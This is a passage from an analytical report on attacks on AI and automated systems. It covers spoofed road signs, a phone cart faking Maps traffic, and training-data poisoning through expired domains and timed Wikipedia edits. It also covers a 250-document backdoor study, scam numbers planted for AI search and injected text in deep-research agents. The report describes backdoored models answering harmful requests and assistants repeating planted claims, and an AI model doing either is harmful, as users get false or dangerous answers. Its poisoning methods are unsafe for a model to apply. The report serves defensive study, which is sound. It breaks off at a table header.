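With a sign read as 85 and a mapped limit of 35, the car sets its speed to at most 45. If roadworks have lowered the real limit to 20, it still obeys the sign showing 20. An attacker could still slow the car down with a false low limit, which is usually less dangerous. Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that manufacturers were already adding map data of this kind. Mobileye told him that the system McAfee had tested was meant to assist a human driver, and that self-driving cars would not rely on cameras alone.

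McAfee had informed both companies more than four months before it published. Neither planned to repair the existing system. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, and owners could not upgrade to newer hardware. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited. Newer Teslas had stopped using Mobileye's cameras and at the time did not appear to read speed signs.

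### Images with no depth

Projected images, unlike tape and stickers, leave no physical evidence for the police to collect. Schneier (2020), in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, reproduces the summary of a study in which researchers hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The sign appeared for a fraction of a second and made a Tesla on Autopilot stop suddenly in the middle of the road. The researchers also projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked. A Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance product, gave false alerts. The Teslas were Model X cars with two generations of hardware, both newer than the one McAfee had tested.

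Both products treated a flat picture as a solid object because neither checked for depth. They also gave full weight to images that appeared only for an instant. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes an earlier test in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a drone to project a false sign. A tenth of a second was enough to fool the system, and many people would not have noticed the sign. The trick worked best in the late afternoon and at night, but it often worked in fairly bright conditions too.

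Mobileye again rejected the description. It did not count the projected sign as "spoofing", which it defined by how a human could be expected to handle the same input. That definition suits a driver-assistance product, because the driver sees the same road and can correct the mistake, but it suits a driverless car much less well.

A simple rule, such as ignoring anything visible for less than half a second, would filter out the shortest flashes. But a car travelling at 60 mph covers about 13 metres in that time, and sometimes a real child runs into the road without warning. A second sensor that measures distance is a better check, provided that the car does not brake based on the camera alone.

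### Driverless taxis and crashes

Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, told Beene in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to use such tricks before cars became truly autonomous. He hoped manufacturers would have fixed the flaws by then. Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service, so his reason for reassurance no longer applies to them.

People have also interfered with driverless cars using much cruder methods than the researchers did, such as putting traffic cones on them. A cone is hardly a false signal, since there really is an object on the car.

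None of these cases involved a crash traced to a manipulated input. Nobody was hurt in McAfee's test, and Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the Tencent laboratory's research. But both the test and Tesla's statement predate the spread of driverless taxis, and neither rules out a crash with an undiscovered cause. An investigator might establish that a car had misread a sign without learning that somebody had put tape on it and later removed it. If the image was projected, probably only a recording from the car's cameras would reveal the attack.

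Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Beene that these attacks were dangerous because an attacker needs no access to the car: "you just have to access the world that we're in". She wanted regulators to give self-driving cars a vision test. Such a test could include altered signs and projected figures, but a car that passed might still fail on an alteration the testers had not thought of.

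### A handcart of phones on Google Maps

Mobileye expected self-driving cars to use crowdsourced maps, which are built from data that strangers send in, as one of their extra sources. In the same month, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert claimed to have fooled the most popular of these maps, Google Maps. He published a video in which he pulled a small red cart with 99 smartphones along nearly empty streets, including one outside Google's offices. The streets turned from green to red on Google Maps.

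Google estimates traffic partly from the location and speed of phones. Many phones moving slowly along a road normally mean many cars in a jam, and Google may then send other drivers a different way. Weckert did not change the software or the location data. The 99 phones were really there and moving at walking pace, but Google wrongly treated them as 99 vehicles.

9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports the limits Weckert described afterward. Each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The jam appeared only if the cart was moving, and he often had to walk up and down the same street to produce it. When a car using Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map.

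That last detail suggests that Google already had a fairly good second check. If it had simply averaged the speeds, 99 phones at 4 km/h and one car at 50 km/h would have given

(99 × 4 + 50) / 100 ≈ 4.5 km/h

and the street would have stayed red. Google's system evidently gave far more weight to the car, which makes sense, because nobody can drive at normal speed through a real jam. The trick therefore needed a street with almost no traffic, where a false jam would inconvenience the fewest people.

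Another check would be to measure how much space the phones took up. Ninety-nine cars in a single line, at seven metres each, would stretch for nearly 700 metres, while Weckert's phones fitted in a cart. Full buses would complicate this check, because they also carry dozens of phones in one place.

In a good-humoured reply reported by 9to5Google, Google said it enjoyed seeing people use Maps inventively, whether by "car or cart or camel". It added that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". It said it normally treats a large number of devices in one place as evidence of a jam, and that this was a rare case of someone taking advantage of that. Google did not dispute the video, but it released no traffic records that would confirm it and announced no specific fix.

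There are other reasons to believe Weckert. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) quotes a Google Maps engineer who thought the stunt was possible. In a later interview, Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert insisted it was real. The article also mentions that others had repeated it, in one case with only 20 phones. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Maps showed a huge jam on a street full of people, with no cars.

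Weckert kept the date secret to protect the Google accounts on the phones, so outsiders could not compare the video with other traffic data. His descriptions of the phones also differ slightly. He first called them second-hand, but later said he had borrowed and rented them because he could not afford to buy so many. More importantly, nobody has shown that any driver took a detour. The test was probably genuine and run on the live product, with its effect on traffic inferred from how Maps usually works.

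An attacker could fake traffic using software alone, without a cart. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, a 2015 study of Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, used scripts that the company's servers treated as phones on the road. These "Sybil devices", named after the practice of one attacker posing as many users, could report congestion, accidents or police that did not exist. The researchers pointed out that no widely used tool could prove where a phone was. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (2025) observed that joining such an app often requires only an email address.

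*Digital Eyes on the Road* (2026) describes how enough "ghost cars" could make a street appear jammed to a navigation service, which may then send real drivers elsewhere and crowd the surrounding streets. Across a city, the wasted time and fuel could add up to a large cost. Earlier tests support the first part of this argument, that false vehicles can bias congestion estimates. The city-wide cost is a projection, and it depends on how many real drivers are on the road to provide data that offsets the false signals.

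## 2023–2026: Tampering with the text and images that models are trained on

Poisoned training data could do more lasting harm than a false traffic jam, which disappears from the map when the phones leave the street. A model keeps what it has learned until its developers retrain or replace it. But researchers long considered the attack impractical against large language models and image generators, which learn largely from the public web, because they assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data.

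Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, explain that this assumption was reassuring because it implied that the largest models would be the hardest to poison. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train a model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter (internal setting). A model with 600 million parameters then needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. If an attacker must supply 0.1% of those tokens, the share used in an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, that is about 7,100 documents of 1,680 tokens each for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

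### Buying expired web addresses

Researchers had written hundreds of papers on what an attacker could do with poisoned data, but most assumed that the attacker could get it into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways to do that.

The first attack works because many large image datasets don't contain the images themselves. Storing them would be expensive and might infringe copyright, so the maintainer publishes only a list of the images' web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the websites' owners later stop paying for their domain names, and anybody can then buy the names and put different images at the old addresses.

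Suppose the index lists a photograph on a hobbyist's website with the caption "lighthouse at sunset". The hobbyist lets the domain expire, and the new owner puts a picture of a petrol station at the same address. He can't change the caption in the index, so everyone who later downloads the dataset gets a petrol station labelled as a lighthouse.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. In LAION-400M, an index of about 408 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. In COYO-700M, which lists 747 million, 1.51% were. By buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset for $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

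The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out whether people still downloaded the images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message each time, so they did no harm.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. When they tried to make the image generator Stable Diffusion's filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They showed that an attacker could tamper with real datasets, but they demonstrated the damage to models only in the laboratory.

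The researchers proposed a simple defence. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file at all. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hash of each original image, and the downloader discards any image whose hash doesn't match. Six datasets, four of them from LAION, now come with these hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

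Checking downloaded images against their original hashes stops the attack completely for anyone who does it, but it discards a lot of good data. CC3M, an older dataset, began with 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched the original files. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless, but the check would discard them all. This gives developers a reason to leave the check off. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

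### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second way to tamper with training data is through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a false sentence is on a page when the snapshot program copies it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site five minutes later.

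The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikipedia published its starting time. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t₀′ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is the time at which the previous one reached the article. If the last snapshot reached the article on lighthouses nine hours after it began, the next will probably reach it after about nine hours too. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within an hour, and about 32% of the corrections in Wikipedia's edit history took longer than an hour.

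From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when an article will be copied.

These percentages are too high as forecasts. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia would block someone who vandalised articles on that scale. An attacker could more realistically target a few dozen well-chosen articles, which might be enough to plant a false claim about one company or medicine. Souly and colleagues note that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public collection of training text.

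Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that a one-day delay would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Staff at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshots. Neither measure would stop a false statement that no volunteer notices. The wider web is harder to protect because a general crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct it.

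### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Carlini and colleagues showed how to get poisoned data into training sets, but not how much it would take to compromise a large language model. In 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this in the largest experiment of its kind up to then.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this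 behaviour because they could measure it without training the model further for a particular task.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

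The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As a share of the two training sets described earlier, that is

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked about equally well. If attackers had to poison 0.1% of the data, as previously assumed, they would have needed some 155,000 documents for the largest model. That is about 600 times the 250 actually used, which one person could put on a website.

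Counting the documents that contain the trigger suggests why the rest of the data matters so little. If k of them are poisoned and c are clean, gibberish follows the trigger in a share k / (k + c) of them. If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, c is zero and the share is 100%, no matter how many billions of other documents there are. In the toy Bayesian spam filter, by contrast, the spammer had to supply 23% of the messages because "refinance" also appeared in a great deal of real spam. Another reason, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example.

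The researchers found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one test, the trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it further on a small set of examples. The trigger then made it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made hardly any difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial product, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, but they poisoned only their own customised copy.

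Souly and colleagues acknowledge that none of this amounts to a complete attack on a commercial assistant. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents would still be enough for those. It is reasonable to extrapolate that they would, since the number needed stayed flat across a twentyfold range of model sizes.

The study did not test a bigger unknown, whether a backdoor learned from web text survives the safety training that companies give a model before release. Earlier evidence was inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they did not plant them during the first stage of training. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further training on clean text slowly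 weakened the language-switching backdoor.

It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. A backdoor that made a coding assistant insert a subtle security flaw only for one company might need many more examples. The attacker has to publish his documents before knowing which filters the developer will apply, while the developer can examine both the data and the finished model afterwards.

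### Medical misinformation

False claims planted in training data could reach anybody who asks about their subject, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., Nature Medicine, 2025) simulated such an attack on the Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, but comparing their answers with a database of established medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

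In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 documents contain. It is also unclear whether a fixed number of documents would be enough here. Clean text about vaccines is plentiful, so c in the count above is large, which dilutes the attacker's documents. If 250 false documents were added to 10,000 clean ones about a particular vaccine, they would make up 2.4% of the total, compared with 83% if they were added to 50 clean documents about a rare disease. By this reasoning, obscure subjects are much easier to poison than popular ones, and the size of the whole training set matters less than how much of it covers the subject.

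*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, notes that clinical researchers often take models that others have trained and adapt them to tasks such as summarising patients' notes. One poisoned model could therefore affect several hospitals' tools, though nobody has shown that this has happened. Both studies, like the warfarin experiment of 2018, are laboratory demonstrations.

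### Artists and activists

Some people are openly trying to poison commercial models, including artists who want to protect their work from companies that copy it without permission. Nightshade, a free program that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024, makes small changes to an image before the artist publishes it. A painting of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but to an image model its features resemble those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these paintings and their captions learns to draw something like a cat when a user asks for a dog. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output of a version of Stable Diffusion for a single prompt.

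The researchers ran those tests on models they controlled. Artists have published pictures altered with Nightshade, but no public evidence shows that it has damaged a commercial image generator. The tool would also succeed if fear of poisoned pictures made a company stop collecting images from artists' websites, but that would leave no trace in the company's model.

Other projects aim to do damage. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that began in January 2026, whose organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to the human species. They supply links that website owners can hide in their pages, so that AI companies' scrapers (programs that collect web text) also collect an almost endless stream of bad data. A source told The Register that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the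 people behind the project work for major US AI companies, but nobody has confirmed that.

Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many websites would take part and whether companies could easily filter the material out. There are reasons to doubt that the project will do much. It relies on volume and has to compete with all the working code on the web, so it is closer to the vaccine example than to a backdoor with a rare trigger. Developers can also test code by running it, and they can download the poisoned material from the same links, which should help them recognise it elsewhere.

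Members of r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit, invent stories for AI models to absorb. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group had 46,000 followers by August, seven months after its creation, and that its members write in the style of first-person accounts, which AI companies particularly want. The group's best-known success was a false report by the search engine DuckDuckGo that President Trump had died. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the report partly to the group and partly to the AI's own errors. The report appeared in an AI-generated search summary, which draws on pages fetched at the time of the search, so it is not evidence that the stories changed any model.

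A milder approach is to give scrapers useless text. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes a typeface by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype. A font controls only how stored characters look on the screen, so a page can store nonsense that the font displays as normal text, and a program that collects the stored characters gets the nonsense. Developers already filter out a lot of meaningless text, so they will most likely discard the page, which may be enough for its owner.

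No one has shown that any of these campaigns affected the training of a commercial model, though they do show that some people are willing to try. The campaigns may still have worked, since only the companies could compare models trained with and without the suspect pages.

### The ByteDance intern

The most widely reported "poisoning" of a company's models came from inside the company. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models. ByteDance called rumours of 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated", according to Mo and Goh (2024), who covered the lawsuit that followed for Reuters.

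ByteDance sued Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage*. A court later ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元,叫板“AI教母”?* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, adds that he also had to forfeit his wages. The court rejected the claim for 8 million yuan, and ByteDance appealed. The appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

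That month Tian admitted in a podcast that he had interfered with another intern's work, but said it was not poisoning. He said he had used a program written with GPT to stop or stall the other intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's jobs.

Former colleagues responded with a long document signed by three people. According to 凤凰网, they allege that the sabotage lasted about four months, beginning with a small image-generation project and moving on to Goku, a large video-generation project. On 30 July 2024 a team member found altered code on one of the training machines, and login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory.

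Most of these allegations concern changes to the software that runs the training. This report treats such changes as ordinary sabotage by somebody with access, and no outsider could have made them by publishing a web page. However, Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which draws on the same document, reports that somebody corrupted stored training data for the image project's model in a way that routine checks did not reveal. If true, this was a poisoning attack in the strict sense, but it is one side's account, and Tian had not responded to it when these articles appeared.

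Neither version includes an effect on a product that customers used. DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026) reports that ByteDance said the interference affected internal research tasks but not its online business or main large models. The company had an interest in playing down any damage to its products.

Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, an engineer named Wang received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. He was convicted of damaging a computer information system. Deleting a company's files can fall under the same law, so the conviction alone does not show that he poisoned training data.

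### Malware inside model files

Many developers download ready-made models from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish them, and some of those downloads have contained malware. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models there. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the victim's computer. Some of the others may have been researchers' tests.

The cause was Python's "pickle" file format, which developers often used to save models. A pickle file can hold commands as well as numbers, and the computer runs those commands when it opens the file. The attacker adds a few commands to an otherwise normal model.

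These files contain ordinary malicious code and are not attacks on AI, although the malware arrives with a model and the victims are AI developers. The harm does not come from anything the model learned. The malware would work exactly as before if somebody replaced all the model's parameters with random numbers, even though the model itself would become useless.

A newer file format, safetensors, stores only numbers, so it can't carry such commands. It doesn't protect against backdoors, because a backdoor consists of slightly different values for the model's ordinary parameters. An antivirus scanner can search a file for suspicious commands, but no one can read billions of parameters and pick out the ones that make the model misbehave after a certain phrase.

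### Why so few cases are known

No public case shows that an outsider changed what a commercial language model or image generator produced for customers by poisoning its training data, though this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

A well-made backdoor shows no signs until its trigger appears. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models did about as well on standard tests as clean ones, and behaved normally even when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger. Trying every possible three-word trigger from a 10,000-word vocabulary would take a trillion tests, or about 2,700 years at a million tests a day. There are better methods than guessing, but none that would let a company declare a large model free of backdoors.

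Poison without a trigger has visible effects, but they look like ordinary mistakes. If an assistant gives a wrong dose for a medicine, the cause might be a poisoned page, an honest error on a page, or the model's tendency to make things up. An investigator would need the training data, and perhaps a second model trained without the suspect pages, to tell these apart. Companies rarely publish their data, and retraining a large model is very expensive.

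Even a public dataset is hard to search for tampering. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. In CC3M, where they had the original images, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed since the dataset's release. They examined a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. That makes a very large attack unlikely, but they would probably have missed a careful attacker with 1,000 images on a few small domains.

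A company whose model appears to work well has no reason to look for tampering. Even when a team knows something is wrong, finding the cause can take months, as the ByteDance case shows if the former colleagues' account is right. Their training runs were visibly failing, and they had full access to the code, the data and the machines, but they searched for months before a team member came across the altered code by chance.

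Still, the lack of cases is worth something. Suppose each successful attack has a probability d of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 10%, five attacks would all stay hidden 59% of the time, but 50 would all stay hidden only about 0.5% of the time. The absence of reported attacks would then be compatible with a handful of attacks but would practically rule out dozens. If d is only 1%, even 50 attacks would all stay hidden 61% of the time. Nobody knows d, but it is probably much lower for a backdoor that its maker uses sparingly than for a false claim that thousands of users see.

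Attackers may also have made few attempts, because poisoning a model is slow and uncertain. They have to publish their material, wait months for a new model, and hope that the developer collected the material and that its effect survived later training. Companies that want an AI assistant to recommend them, and propagandists such as the Pravda network, have a quicker option if the assistant searches the web. They can publish a page today and check tomorrow whether the assistant repeats it.

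## 2023–2026: Search assistants that repeat planted pages

A search assistant is a search engine or chatbot that looks up web pages and writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work this way, as do Perplexity and ChatGPT when they search the web. Scammers have used planted pages to pass off their own phone numbers as airlines' helplines.

### How one page can decide an answer

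On its help pages, the search engine DuckDuckGo explains that its Search Assist feature scans the web for relevant content, writes a brief answer from it and links to one or two sources. In a little more detail, a typical search assistant works like this:

1. The user asks a question, and the software turns it into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a short extract.
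3. The software selects some of the pages and passes their extracts or full text to a language model.
4. The model reads the question and the selected material together and writes an answer.

An outsider can influence the second and third steps just by publishing a page. In the fourth step, the model can compare the pages with one another and with what it learned in training, but it usually has no other way to check them.

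This works well when many people have written about the subject. Suppose the plumber from the start of this report publishes three of his fake rankings. In a small town, there may be only two honest pages about local plumbers. An assistant that reads five pages then reads all of them, and three recommend him. In a city with 2,000 honest pages, an assistant that picked five pages at random would come across one of his with a probability of only

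1 − (2,000 / 2,003)⁵ ≈ 0.7%

Search engines don't pick pages at random, so a page written to match the question has a much better chance of being picked than it would in a random draw. But the plumber still has more competition in the city. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a "data void".

Matching the wording of the user's question also helps a page after the model has retrieved it. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding by Wan, Wallace and Klein that such text convinces language models most. If someone asks for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a model will probably recommend a shop that claims to sell exactly that, even if the claim is false.

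Search assistants can also repeat bad information that no attacker planted. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke, an incident recounted in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). Whoever wrote the joke could not have had an AI summary in mind. There were probably few pages contradicting it, because people rarely need to write that glue does not belong on pizza.

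Errors can also pass from one AI system to another. PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* describes research by Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, that began with a "phantom" Google update in September 2025. She traced how AI search picks up mass-produced AI text and presents it to users as fact.

### Fake airline helplines

Alex Rivlin, an estate agent in Las Vegas, was trying to book a shuttle for a European cruise when Google's AI Overviews gave him a false customer service number. Fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card within 24 hours, according to Jacobs in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. An entry in the OECD's monitor, *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), also mentions victims with financial losses and unauthorised charges, though Rivlin may be one of them.

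Scammers had been planting fake helpline numbers in ordinary search results for years. Ordinary results show a user several links, so the user may notice that the airline's own site gives a different number, but an AI summary may present a single number as official.

Security companies soon found organised campaigns. In October 2025, *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025), a report for the security company CYJAX, described more than 150 fake support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. Two months later another security company, Aurascape, explained more clearly how such a campaign works. Aurascape believed it had found the first real-world campaign to make AI systems recommend scam numbers, but Woodard's report and the OECD's entry from August show that it was not the first.

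The scammers uploaded documents to hacked government and university websites, which search engines tend to treat as reliable. They also filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and the same phone numbers. According to Gizmodo, which read Aurascape's full report, the scammers copied the wording of likely questions, used a simple question-and-answer format, and repeated the brand and number several times in each document. Using these sites makes a page more likely to appear in the assistant's search results, and the format makes the number easy for the model to quote.

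When Aurascape's researchers asked an assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews returned several false Emirates numbers, with booking instructions.

Aurascape sells protection against such risks, and its announcement names no victims. Gizmodo could not reproduce the result. When its reporter later asked Perplexity for an Emirates number, it refused to give one, warned that many of those online were misrepresented as official, and sent the reporter to the airline's website. The refusal may have been a response to Aurascape's findings, or the answer may vary from one attempt to the next. But a third security company, ZeroFox, found much the same method, which used documents on university and government sites and posts on the book site Goodreads.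 Google's search engine and its Gemini chatbot both presented one of the planted numbers as genuine.

A wrong phone number alone is poor evidence of an attack. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* that chatbots often get companies' numbers wrong anyway. The airline cases are convincing because the researchers also found the planted pages, with the same numbers on many unrelated sites.

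In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported attacks on a much larger scale. A detection system they built found active attacks against 374 brands. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) lists airlines, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and banks such as Chase and Wells Fargo among the targets. Thousands of new posts appeared every day. The scammers put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems could still read the numbers. Even after a website removed a post, copies in web archives could still reach the assistants.

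The figure of 374 brands measures what the scammers attempted, not how many people received a false number or called it, and Globes gives no count of victims. Victims may also be hard to count, because the call centres often do provide the service the caller wanted, such as cancelling a flight, but charge far more than the airline would. A caller whose flight is cancelled may never find out that the helpline was fake.

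The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google classed misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had broken into their systems.

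OpenAI's reason is weak. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask for an airline's number and the assistant gives a false one only 2% of the time. An engineer who tries the question ten times will probably see nothing wrong, since the chance of ten correct answers is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The scammers would still reach 200 people a day. Google's answer is more defensible as a matter of definition, because the software contains no programming mistake, but it doesn't settle who should handle such reports.

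An assistant can guard fairly well against planted phone numbers by taking a company's number only from the company's own website, or by sending the user there, as Perplexity did, but most questions have no such authoritative source.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort it takes to plant a false claim on a subject that nobody else has covered. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the trick took 20 minutes. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he cited a South Dakota championship that never took place as evidence for the ranking. He invented some of his rivals, and others were real journalists who had agreed to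 appear.

Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Only Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not.

Germain tested live products with facts he had made up himself, so the assistants could only have got them from him. But he had also chosen about the easiest subject possible. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line. The assistants had no other pages to compare with Germain's. They should have told users that the ranking came from the winner's own website.

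The test therefore provides little evidence about whether one article could change an assistant's advice on laptops or mortgages. Many commercially useful questions, though, such as the best dentist in a suburb or the best software for a small trade, fall somewhere between those topics and the one tested. The test is also not strong evidence that Claude resists planted pages in general, because it covers one claim on one subject.

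### Thirteen words in a Reddit thread

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech attacked deep-research agents, using subjects that many people have written about. These agents break a question into many searches and write a long report with sources. They should be harder to fool than a simple search assistant, because an attacker cannot predict their searches and they read more pages.

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved were on sites where the public writes the content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. The same pages also kept coming back. For each page u, the researchers calculated

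recurrence(u) = questions that led the agent to u / all questions on the topic

One YouTube video turned up for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker who adds a comment to such a page can reach everyone who asks about the topic, however they phrase the question.

For the main attack, the researchers picked the public page that each agent retrieved most often on a topic and added about 13 words to the search engine's short extract of that page. In one case, they used the words to recommend a fictitious restaurant, Sol Azteca, to anyone looking for the best Mexican food near Austin. The agent's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and linked to the Reddit thread whose extract they had altered.

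Nobody posted anything on Reddit. The researchers' software intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added the words there, so that real users would not come across them. The attack could succeed only if the search engine returned the chosen page and the agent then used the added text:

P(mention) = P(page retrieved) × P(mention | page retrieved)

| Agent | Page retrieved | Fake entity mentioned when page retrieved | Fake entity mentioned overall |
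|---|---|---|---|
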